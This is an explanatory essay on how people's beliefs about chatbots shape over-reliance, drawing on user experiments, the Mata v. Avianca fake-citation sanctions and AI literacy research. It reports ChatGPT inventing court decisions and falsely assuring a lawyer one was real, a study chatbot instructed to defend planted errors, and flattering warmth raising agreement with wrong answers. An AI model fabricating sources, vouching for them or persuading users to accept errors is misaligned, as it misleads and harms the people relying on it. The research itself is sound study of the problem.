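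A check can also raise false alarms. A tool might catch 90% of false citations and wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones. If half of all citations are false, nine in ten of its alarms are correct, but if only 2% are false, fewer than one in six are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that verify citations, concludes for this reason that language models are useful for this task mainly where false citations are common or where a person reviews the alarms.

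A folk theory can affect two of the terms in the rule: how likely the user thinks an error is, and how likely they think a given check is to find it. For example, someone who thinks of the chatbot as a database may overestimate the chance that asking it for its sources will expose an error.

Even when people know that more is at stake, they may still over-rely on AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 812 people in which access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. Higher stakes reduced the boost that the advice gave to people's confidence, but did not significantly reduce the loss in accuracy.

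### Why experiments with half the answers wrong can mislead

Researchers often make half of the answers wrong to get more data on over-reliance from each participant. If only 10% were wrong, a participant who answered six questions would see fewer than one wrong answer on average. The share of wrong answers does not automatically change the over-reliance rate, because the formula divides by the number of wrong answers shown, but it can change whether a remedy appears to work.

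With 50 wrong answers in 100, group A makes 65 correct decisions: it accepts 45 right answers and rejects 20 wrong ones. Group B, which saw the warning, also makes 65, so the warning looks harmless. With 10 wrong answers in 100, group A makes 85 correct decisions and group B only 73. An experiment with half the answers wrong could therefore lead to the adoption of a warning that does more harm than good in daily use.

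People may also behave differently when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while standard laboratory searches contain a target half the time. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra cases into the normal workload of a practice of 14 radiologists, where even with these additions only about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory set where cancer was common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026)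 found that people who label data also missed fewer targets as targets became more common, but raised more false alarms.

Something similar happens when people review an AI's work. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters while a mock AI model drew boxes around its suggestions. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. If chatbot users react the same way, they will accept a larger share of wrong answers in daily use than in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, and that share could rise as chatbots improve. The size of the effect is hard to predict because it depends on people noticing how often errors occur, which is easier when the error is a boxed letter than when it is a plausible fabrication.

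### Who checked in an experiment on web search

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded checking as it happened. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer with working links to sources. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong, and the other three were right. The chatbot was based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could search the web to answer follow-up questions. Participants could also press a button for a Google search or use any other tool, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. They earned a small bonus for correct answers.

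Most participants checked either all six questions or none. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for every question, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Participants rarely followed the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the non-AI pages opened.

Participants' trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether they opened such pages, and more trusting people opened them less often. Participants were not detectably more likely to open them when the chatbot's answer was wrong, although under the rule above people should check where an error is most likely.

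Participants also rated how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. When they rated a question as difficult, they were more likely to consult a non-AI page and much less likely to agree with the chatbot. But they became less likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, so this belief seems to have affected their general willingness to agree more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave the rating after answering, so some may have called a question difficult because they had just rejected the chatbot's answer.

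Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they knew seven technical terms, including "token" and "hallucination". Those who claimed to know the terms better were no more likely to check the chatbot's answers, but they did better when it was wrong, perhaps because they judged what they read more skilfully. The questionnaire did not cover how participants thought chatbots worked, so the result can't be attributed to any particular folk theory.

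### The effect of a warm tone

Each participant also got either a warm or a neutral chatbot at random. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

Warmth multiplied the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer by about 2.1 (p = .030, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect). It multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.9 (p = .057). Because only the first result met the usual cut-off of .05, Yazan and colleagues describe warmth as raising agreement when the chatbot is wrong. But the two estimates are almost the same size, and the data fit equally well with warmth making people readier to accept any answer. In that case, a cooler tone would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

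Warmth did not noticeably change who checked the answers. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the answers, only seven mentioned warmth, and four of those saw it as a bad sign. So most participants either did not notice its influence or did not think it worth reporting.

### Does consulting a second AI help?

Participants who consulted other AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, answered more questions correctly. Opening other web pages did not predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI could be a good alternative to web search, but their analysis gives reasons to doubt that it caused the higher accuracy.

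They separated differences between people from differences within each person. People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate (p < .001), but participants were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual (p = .978). If the second AI's answers were helping, participants should have been most accurate on the questions where they used it most. Perhaps people who consult several AIs are more careful, or better at weighing conflicting answers. The within-person result does not rule out a benefit, though, because participants may have turned to a second AI on the questions they found hardest, which would hide any help it gave.

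Opening AI pages was also clearly linked to accuracy only when the first chatbot was right, and the link was not significant when it was wrong. A second AI may therefore have reassured people who doubted a correct answer, which would reduce under-reliance without catching many errors.

Agreement between AIs can also mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time when one AI confirmed their wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues logged which AI tools participants opened but not what those tools answered, so they could not tell how often the second AI repeated the first one's mistake.

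Web search probably did poorly largely because of the questions. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which sources conflict, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The intended answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, which a Wikipedia page ranked above Colombia. Participants did worst on the question of when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Yazan and colleagues counted 2009, for France, as correct and 2000, for Estonia, as wrong, although they acknowledge that the answer depends on the exact wording.

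Searching the web should work better for something like a voter registration deadline, which people can read directly on an official website. To find out what each kind of check contributes, researchers could randomly assign people to use a second AI, a web search or neither, and record the answers they find.

### What people say and what logs record

Logs are intrusive, so most evidence about checking comes from asking people. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, from the winter of 2024–25. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant described checking more when a mistake would matter more, when they knew too little to judge the answer, or when the answer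 seemed illogical.

"Always" is hard to take literally, because some participants who said they verified everything also admitted relying on a chatbot's summaries without question. They may not have thought of a summary as information that needs checking. Ryser and colleagues recommend comparing such statements with chat logs. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. That figure can be higher than the 11% who never check because people who check selectively also rely on unchecked output some of the time.

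The experiment by Yazan and colleagues allows a rough comparison of what people say with what they do. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 33 participants described always checking, 115 described checking under certain conditions and 51 did not mention checking. The logs recorded 82 participants opening non-AI pages on every question and 54 on only some. Selective checking was therefore far more common in people's descriptions than in their behaviour. The descriptions may still have been accurate, because the question was about trust rather than frequency, and someone who normally checks only difficult answers might well check six difficult ones in a row.

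Logs are also an imperfect measure of checking. A participant may have opened a page without reading it, or could have avoided the extension by using another browser window. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned that they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. A log of web pages doesn't show when someone recognises an error from their own knowledge, and it would have made the engineering students who compared answers with their lecture slides look like people who never check.

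### Behavioural signs of over-reliance

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in what users do with the answer itself. They gave 77 participants three kinds of task, 15 minutes for each attempt, and a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to include errors and defend them. Participants ranked 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, they measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. For the ranking, they measured it as how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

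Software logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, then grouped similar stretches of 10 to 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues found five patterns linked to over-reliance:

- In trip planning, high over-reliers often pasted five or six times a minute without editing, while low over-reliers pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- In the summary and trip tasks, low over-reliers read the instructions carefully at the start.
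- In the ranking task, high over-reliers went back to the chatbot for each item. Low over-reliers read its answer first and then did the ranking themselves.
- In the summary task, high over-reliers moved large blocks of text, while low over-reliers edited particular words and phrases.
- In the ranking task, some high over-reliers paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and then accepted it.

The link between pasting and over-reliance comes partly from how over-reliance is measured. Pasting a whole paragraph copies its planted errors, while a shorter summary has less room for them. The scores for the summary and the trip also count only the errors people kept, not the correct material they threw out. Heavy editing could therefore go with greater under-reliance without the study showing it.

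The patterns also do not show when a participant went wrong. Liu and colleagues gave each stretch of behaviour the person's score for the whole task, so someone who pasted often in one stretch may have made their errors in another. They acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. A designer could respond to frequent pasting by offering help with checking, but a teacher would be wrong to treat it as proof that a student has not checked.

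The fifth pattern, which Liu and colleagues observed in nine people, is the most relevant to beliefs about chatbots. These users suspected an error and took their doubts back to the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its answer. One told it why they disagreed with its ranking, and "it convinced me". Others asked about particular items, such as why salt tablets would be useful. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes would have given these users little new information, because they already suspected one.

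## When users think the chatbot looks answers up

What a user does about a suspected mistake depends partly on where they think it came from. Nearly half of respondents in the Searchlight survey chose the look-up theory, which holds that a chatbot fetches its answers from a store of information. Such a system can go wrong because the store has no entry on the subject, the entry is wrong, or the wording of the question leads the system to the wrong entry.

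Shoufan and Esmaeil's students gave versions of all three explanations. One assumed that the answer was "not in its training data or out of its expertise". Another thought that people keep repeating the same false things until ChatGPT believes them too. Others blamed prompts that were ambiguous, incomplete or badly structured. Each explanation has some truth, and a person could accept any of them without thinking that the chatbot looks answers up. But the look-up theory leaves out errors that arise while the model generates the answer. Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that the theory can lead people to assume that fabrication would disappear if the data were complete.

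Some chatbot output also supports the theory. Lin notes that models can reproduce parts of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages, although most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. A user who asks for the opening of a famous speech may get nearly the same words as a stored text. A user who asks for an obscure court ruling may get new text in the style of a ruling, and nothing on the screen shows the difference.

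### What the theory predicts

Users who think that a chatbot's answers come from a database will probably trust specific details. A database contains a page number only if someone entered it, so a precise answer looks like a record the system found. But a language model can generate a page number whether or not the page exists. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students treated a lack of sources as a sign of fabrication, which suggests that an invented reference could reassure them. The evidence for this prediction comes from what people say in surveys and in court, not from experiments comparing people with different beliefs.

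Users with the look-up theory should also expect errors mainly on obscure topics, where the database is likely to have gaps. They would be partly right, because models do worst on facts that few texts mention. But where a database would return nothing, a chatbot may still give an answer. One question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but the chatbots the researchers tried usually got this wrong, even with access to web search. The wrong answer that participants saw was BlackRock.

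In the same experiment, when participants said they knew a topic better, they were more likely to agree with a wrong answer. A rise of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.5. Participants may have thought the chatbot was unlikely to be wrong about something well known. But the wrong answers came from common misleading search results, so participants may also have recognised them. For example, Asian elephants were the wrong answer to the question about mirrors, and the study that showed elephants recognising themselves is better known than the earlier one on dolphins.

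Finally, if users think the chatbot looks answers up, they will probably reword the question when they doubt an answer, as they would after poor search results. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students had tried prompting repeatedly and said the chatbot went back to its first mistake. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the more trusting participants opened fewer other pages and were more likely to send the chatbot a message. This fits the prediction, but the analysis didn't separate reworded questions from other messages.

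### *Mata v. Avianca*

The fullest account of someone acting on the look-up theory comes from the court order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Judge Castel penalised two New York lawyers and their firm for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to find earlier decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

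Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine", though it could not yet search the web. According to a news report reproduced by Washington Courts, he also believed it had greater reach than standard databases.

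He began by asking ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". A search engine would have treated these as instructions to narrow or extend a list of real results. Instead, they made ChatGPT more likely to produce text that looked like federal decisions, and it generated summaries and excerpts of cases that did not exist.

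Schwartz used his firm's research service to confirm two of the cases ChatGPT had given him. He also looked for the full text of another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He testified that he thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and that it might be unpublished or hard to access. If ChatGPT could search more sources than the databases covered, a case missing from them would be no surprise, so his theory let him explain away a result that should have warned him.

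Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases, and in April Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz compiled the excerpts from ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the accompanying statement describing them as what an "online database" had made available. The *Varghese* excerpt had a docket number, a page reference and the names of three real judges, but the number and reference belonged to two other cases, and one of the judges sat on a different court. It began with a claim about one man's death, then discussed another man whom an airline had refused to let board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

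Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case existed and was available on two legal databases, but this reply was not evidence that the case was real. In May he submitted screenshots of the exchange and suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him, but in June he said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake.

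Schwartz still partly held his theory after the discovery. In his June statement, he recalled realising that there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects" of ChatGPT, as if it had searched, but badly. In the same statement, he also described it as responding to prompts without regard for the truth, which is closer to the autocomplete theory.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and rejected Schwartz's claim that until May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. Schwartz was trying to avoid sanctions, so he had a reason to stress his mistaken belief. The look-up theory plausibly explains why he cited the cases, but it is a much weaker explanation of why the statement he drafted for LoDuca in April did not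 mention that he had been unable to find *Varghese*.

### Court cases since 2023

Many similar cases have followed. Charlotin's public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, usually fake citations, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

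It is hard to say how much of the growth comes from more fabricated citations and how much from courts getting better at spotting them. eDiscovery Today doubts the second explanation, arguing that better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak because a case enters the list only if a court discusses the problem. If a judge overlooked a fake citation in 2023, there may be no decision to find now.

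The list also cannot show how common the look-up theory is. It covers only people whom a court caught, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. It records very little about how the mistakes happened. By Vaquill AI's count, it does not name the AI tool in 466 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers. People can also file fake citations for reasons unrelated to the look-up theory. Someone who knows that chatbots invent cases may run out of time to check. LoDuca signed Mata's court papers because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, so his mistake did not come from a belief about chatbots.

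### What web search changes

Schwartz was wrong about ChatGPT in early 2023, but chatbots can now look things up by searching the web. They can still misreport what they find. Lawyers can buy research tools that retrieve documents in this way, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that reported that these tools still fabricate at rates of 17% to 33%. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, the lawyer responsible admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool sold to lawyers.

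Lin suggests asking whether a system relies only on its weights or also retrieves current information. The answer affects what a user should check. In either case, Lin also suggests asking how anyone has verified the main claims.

If the chatbot has not searched, its answer comes from its weights and the conversation, and any reference in it may be invented. The user should look up each reference outside the chatbot and check that the title, number and date all belong to the same work. Looking up the page reference for *Varghese* would have led to a different case. If a work is missing from a catalogue that ought to contain it, the user should suspect the reference before the catalogue. If a reference is fake, the user needs to find another source for the claim or remove the claim too. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), a court in Oregon found that lawyers had corrected nothing when they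 deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support.

When a chatbot accurately reports a page it has found, the remaining risk is that the page is wrong or out of date. The look-up theory works well here, because the user is right to worry about the quality of the sources. One question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but by 29 November Guyana ranked first in the sources. A user should therefore check who published the page and when, and whether a more authoritative source exists.

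A chatbot can also link to a real page that does not support its claim. On the forest question, chatbots sometimes answered French Guiana. A page could correctly report that French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, but this would not make it the *country* with the most, because it is a French territory. The genuine cases in Schwartz's brief had a similar problem. According to Castel, only one fully supported the point Schwartz cited it for, and one other partly supported its point. A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would not have found this problem.

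Unsupported claims were common in early AI search engines. Liu, Zhang and Liang audited several of them in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Current products may do better, but checking a claim still means finding the passage in the source and comparing the two, including details such as the country or year. People who think the chatbot looks answers up have little reason to do this, because they would expect an answer to match its source.

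One answer can mix all of these. A chatbot might take a deadline from an official page, add an exception from its weights and put the same link after both sentences, so the user has to check each claim separately. Chatbots with web search also do not always provide working links. Yazan and colleagues had to keep generating answers until they got some in which every link worked. Half of the answers their participants saw were still wrong, so a working link did not show whether an answer was right.

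### Chatbots compared with search engines

If people treat a chatbot as a better search engine, it matters whether they make better or worse decisions with it than with an ordinary one. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to choose delivery vehicles by finding which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or an AI tool that gave direct answers without links. The tool was built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was current when the experiment ran in spring 2023. For the last pair, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the tool often got wrong, because it confused the figure with the seats up and the figure with the seats down.

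| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last pair | 93% | 47% |

The 47% is an average across people who got a right answer from the tool and people who got a wrong one. Of the 51 people who used it, 27 got a wrong answer about the last pair and all 27 accepted it, so over-reliance was 100%. The other 24 got a right answer and chose correctly. Across a hundred such decisions, the tool would save about three hours, but on these figures users would accept nearly every mistake it made. The dimensions of a popular car are not an obscure topic, so someone who expected errors only on obscure topics would have had no reason to check.

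The experiment comes closest to testing whether people reword their questions. Nobody who got a wrong answer did, probably because nobody noticed the error. Wording did affect the answers, though. Among people who sent a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's question, while those who got a right answer had tended to use their own words. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got correct answers. Rewording can help, but when two wordings produce different answers, the user still needs an outside source to tell which is right. Repeating the question exactly would have been worse than useless, since the tool always gave the same reply to the same words.

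In a study by Spatharioti and colleagues, participants rated an AI tool as highly as a search engine for reliability. Those who rated it highly mentioned needing very specific search terms, while those who rated it lower complained about the lack of sources. The comment about search terms is what one would expect from people who blame errors on badly worded questions. But the researchers had introduced the tool as an "AI-generated search tool" without explaining how it worked, so participants may have inferred from the name that it looked things up.

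The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* describes another early experiment with a similar result. On a task of fact-checking a news story, people who used ChatGPT scored 5.83 on average and people who used Google scored 8.37. Again, whether ChatGPT answered correctly depended on how people worded the question.

Later comparisons are more favourable to chatbots. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* reports an experiment in which 1,503 Americans picked the best of three smartphones or theme parks, using either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool. A custom browser recorded which other websites they opened. ChatGPT users opened fewer sites but did just as well, according to Yazan and colleagues' summary. Yazan and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2025) with 24 search tasks, in which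 people performed equally well with Microsoft's Bing Chat and its ordinary search engine but felt more successful with the chatbot.

These results are compatible with those of Spatharioti and colleagues. If a chatbot is right on most of the tasks in an experiment, people who open fewer pages lose little accuracy on average, even if they do worse on the tasks it gets wrong. Si and colleagues (2024), whom Yazan and colleagues also cite, found that people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but less accurate when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Users' confidence is a poor guide to such errors. In a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several said that the answers "sounded reasonable".

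Giving people both a chatbot and a search engine does not necessarily solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues (2024) let people search the web to answer medical questions, those who also had an AI's answers checked less and got fewer questions right than those who had no AI, although searching did help. Searching can also mislead people. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. A search is most useful when the user knows which source would settle the question, such as a law report for a court decision or the manufacturer's specifications for a car's cargo space.

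## When users think the chatbot only predicts words

The autocomplete theory holds that a chatbot only predicts words. If the lawyer Steven Schwartz had believed it, ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was a real case would have given him no reason to think so, because he would have seen the assurance as more predicted text. Three of the theory's best-known slogans come from writers who were making more specific arguments.

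### Where the slogans came from

The term "stochastic parrots" predates ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models were getting too big. They cited an estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They also argued that web text over-represents the views of dominant groups, and that developers were collecting more of it than anyone could document.

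The parrot comparison comes from a passage about how readers interpret text. People make sense of each other's words by working out what the speaker knows and intends, and they do the same with text from a model. In one example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked who led a Russian mercenary group and produced a long biography full of dates and military posts. Bender and colleagues argued that readers supply the coherence of such text themselves, because the model combines sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". Their argument is about where meaning comes from and doesn't address how often the text is true.

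*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) argues that ChatGPT holds a compressed approximation of the web's text, much as a JPEG saves space by discarding detail from an image. Chiang, a science-fiction writer, compares it to a faulty photocopier that saved space by storing a single image for parts of a page that looked alike. When it copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, it labelled all three 14.13. Like the wrong room sizes, ChatGPT's fabrications are perfectly readable, and users can find them only by comparing them with the original. This analogy is more useful to a user than "just autocomplete" because it shows how to check an answer.

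*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on a computer-science blog, compares training to making orange-juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness in what people happened to write, and the chatbot adds randomness back when it answers. This explains why a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time better than Chiang's comparison does, since a JPEG always opens as the same picture.

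The third slogan, "ChatGPT is bullshit", is the title of a 2024 paper by the Glasgow philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. The paper soon had more than 400,000 readings, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*. They used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They objected to "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. In their view, a chatbot produces true and false answers by the same process.

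Lin notes that people now use all three phrases without the arguments behind them. A reader who knows only the word "parrot" may conclude that a chatbot can only repeat, which is a stronger claim than the original paper's argument about costs, data and readers required.

### What the theory predicts

If the same process produces every sentence, errors can occur on any topic. Fluency is no evidence of truth, because the process produces fluent text whether or not the content is true. References, page numbers and the chatbot's own assurances that it is right are no evidence either. A user who follows this reasoning should check everything against a source outside the chatbot.

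The autocomplete theory protects users well against the mistakes that the look-up theory encourages. In the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, someone who held it would have had a reason to doubt the wrong cargo-space figure, even though the car was popular and the number was precise.

The theory doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose again that fixing a wrong reference takes an hour and that opening the source exposes nine in ten wrong references. Suppose also that a chatbot gets 1% of its references to famous books wrong and 30% of its references to obscure articles. Opening the source then saves an average of about half a minute of fixing for a famous book (0.01 × 0.9 × 60) and about 16 minutes for an obscure article (0.3 × 0.9 × 60). A user who assumes that 10% of all references are wrong would spend up to 5.4 minutes checking either one, which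 is too long for the book and may be too short for the article.

Users rarely keep checking every answer for long. If they mostly ask about famous books, nearly every check will confirm the answer, and they may reasonably lower their estimate of the error rate to 1%. But if they apply that estimate to everything, checking a source never seems worth more than half a minute, so they stop checking the obscure articles too. Neither distrusting every answer nor relaxing later helps them tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

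People may also hold the theory without applying it. Many of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students judged answers by how they seemed, which is a poor guide to accuracy if a chatbot only predicts plausible words.

The slogan that a chatbot only predicts words leaves out that it learned from text and that its predictions are worse on topics where it had little text. Someone who believes this fuller version has a reason to check what a chatbot says about an obscure article before checking what it says about a famous book. The fuller version also fits the result by Kalai and colleagues about rarely mentioned facts.

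### Whether to teach it

Shoufan and Esmaeil want teachers to tell students explicitly that a language model picks probable next words and does not retrieve facts. Otherwise, they expect students who picture a database to keep underestimating the risk of fabrication. They also recommend teaching specific ways to check facts, because students who already attribute errors to word prediction may still underestimate how much this limits a chatbot's reliability. Their survey didn't test whether any of this teaching works.

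*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also recommends teaching people how AI systems work. It adds that developers could publish simple summaries of how well a system can be expected to perform, since ordinary users can do little with a score on a technical test. Such summaries would address the theory's main weakness.

Lin accepts that language models predict the next token. But he objects to treating this as a full description of the product, because it confuses what a model does in pretraining with what the deployed system can do after further training and with tools. He finds the same confusion in the Association for Psychological Science's AI policy, which warns that models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". He would rather ask which tools and prompts produced the content and how anyone checked it against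 primary sources. His criticism is a little unfair, since the policy says only that models *can* do this, which is true. His question is still more useful to an editor, because the answer would show whether anyone had looked up a reference.

The two positions lead to different advice once a chatbot can search the web. A student who has learned that chatbots never retrieve facts will look for invented references, when the more likely error may be citing a real page that doesn't support the claim. The lesson still applies to the last step, because the model generates its summary of the page word by word. Hicks and his co-authors doubted that connecting a chatbot to a database or search engine would help much, but retrieval made GPT-4 considerably more accurate on FreshQA.

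Calculation has changed even more. Chiang reported that GPT-3 could nearly always add or subtract two-digit numbers but was right only 10% of the time with five digits, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. He took this as a sign that the model had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. A chatbot that writes and runs a short program gets the digits from the computer, so redoing the sum by hand is mostly a waste of time. But the chatbot can still choose the wrong calculation. If someone asks for average sales and the program averages the wrong column, the arithmetic will be correct but the answer will be wrong, so the user needs to check which column it used.

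Mathematics most strongly challenges the belief that chatbots only predict words. Lin describes AlphaGeometry, which solves Olympiad geometry problems by combining a language model with a program that makes logical deductions, and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model guides a search for better solutions. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Newer systems have proved much harder results. Users who assume that a word predictor can't prove a theorem will reject correct proofs, which is under-reliance.

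These successes don't carry over to every answer, though. Lin points out that such a search works best when something can score each attempt against explicit criteria, and less well when the criteria are unclear. A program can test a proof or a piece of code, but there is no comparable test for a summary of a novel or advice about a quarrel with a colleague.

Under-reliance can also hurt performance outside mathematics. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later trial on the same cases, the doctor and the AI each made an assessment, and the AI then combined the two. Doctors working this way scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional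 resources. The first trial shows how much users can lose by not using good answers, but we can't attribute its result to the autocomplete theory because we don't know what the doctors believed about language models.

On balance, Lin describes current products better, and Shoufan and Esmaeil are right about answers that come from the model's weights alone. A teacher could combine the two views by explaining that a chatbot generates every sentence, sometimes from material it has fetched or tested, and that users should find out whether it did. Lin would also like people to specify the decoding rule. Most users can't see that rule, but they can often see whether the chatbot searched or ran a program.

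### Whether people who know more about AI rely on it better

Studies that measure AI literacy have produced mixed results on whether people who understand AI are harder to mislead. AI literacy means knowing how AI works and how to use and judge it, so it includes far more than the autocomplete theory. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) includes in its framework the expectation that greater AI literacy will shift students away from handing work over and towards verifying it.

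Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, mostly tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions instead of asking how much they thought they knew. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would use a chatbot for four assignments, including a report on the start of the First World War and a poem about falling in love in Venice. Students who knew more were less keen to use one. Each additional right answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so students ten answers apart differed by about half a point.

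Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program could rate jokes may imagine that it has a sense of humour and be impressed, while someone who knows about pattern matching is not impressed. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to represent the American population, those who scored lower described AI as more magical, and this statistically accounted for part of the link.

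However, willingness to use AI is different from over-reliance. On the students' scale, having the chatbot do the whole assignment and then fact-checking it counted as 4, while taking only ideas from it counted as 2. A student who checked carefully could therefore score higher than one who accepted a false idea without checking it. Greater willingness may still lead to more mistakes in total, because people who use chatbots more have more chances to accept wrong answers, even if they accept the same share of them.

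Knowing more about AI did not make people dismissive of it either. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored higher on knowledge of AI rated it as more capable and feared it less. In another study, higher scorers were keener on AI for tasks that did not seem to need human qualities. These findings are hard to reconcile with Longoni's explanation to Stone in the journal's press release, *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*, that people familiar with AI focus on its technical limitations and ethical challenges.

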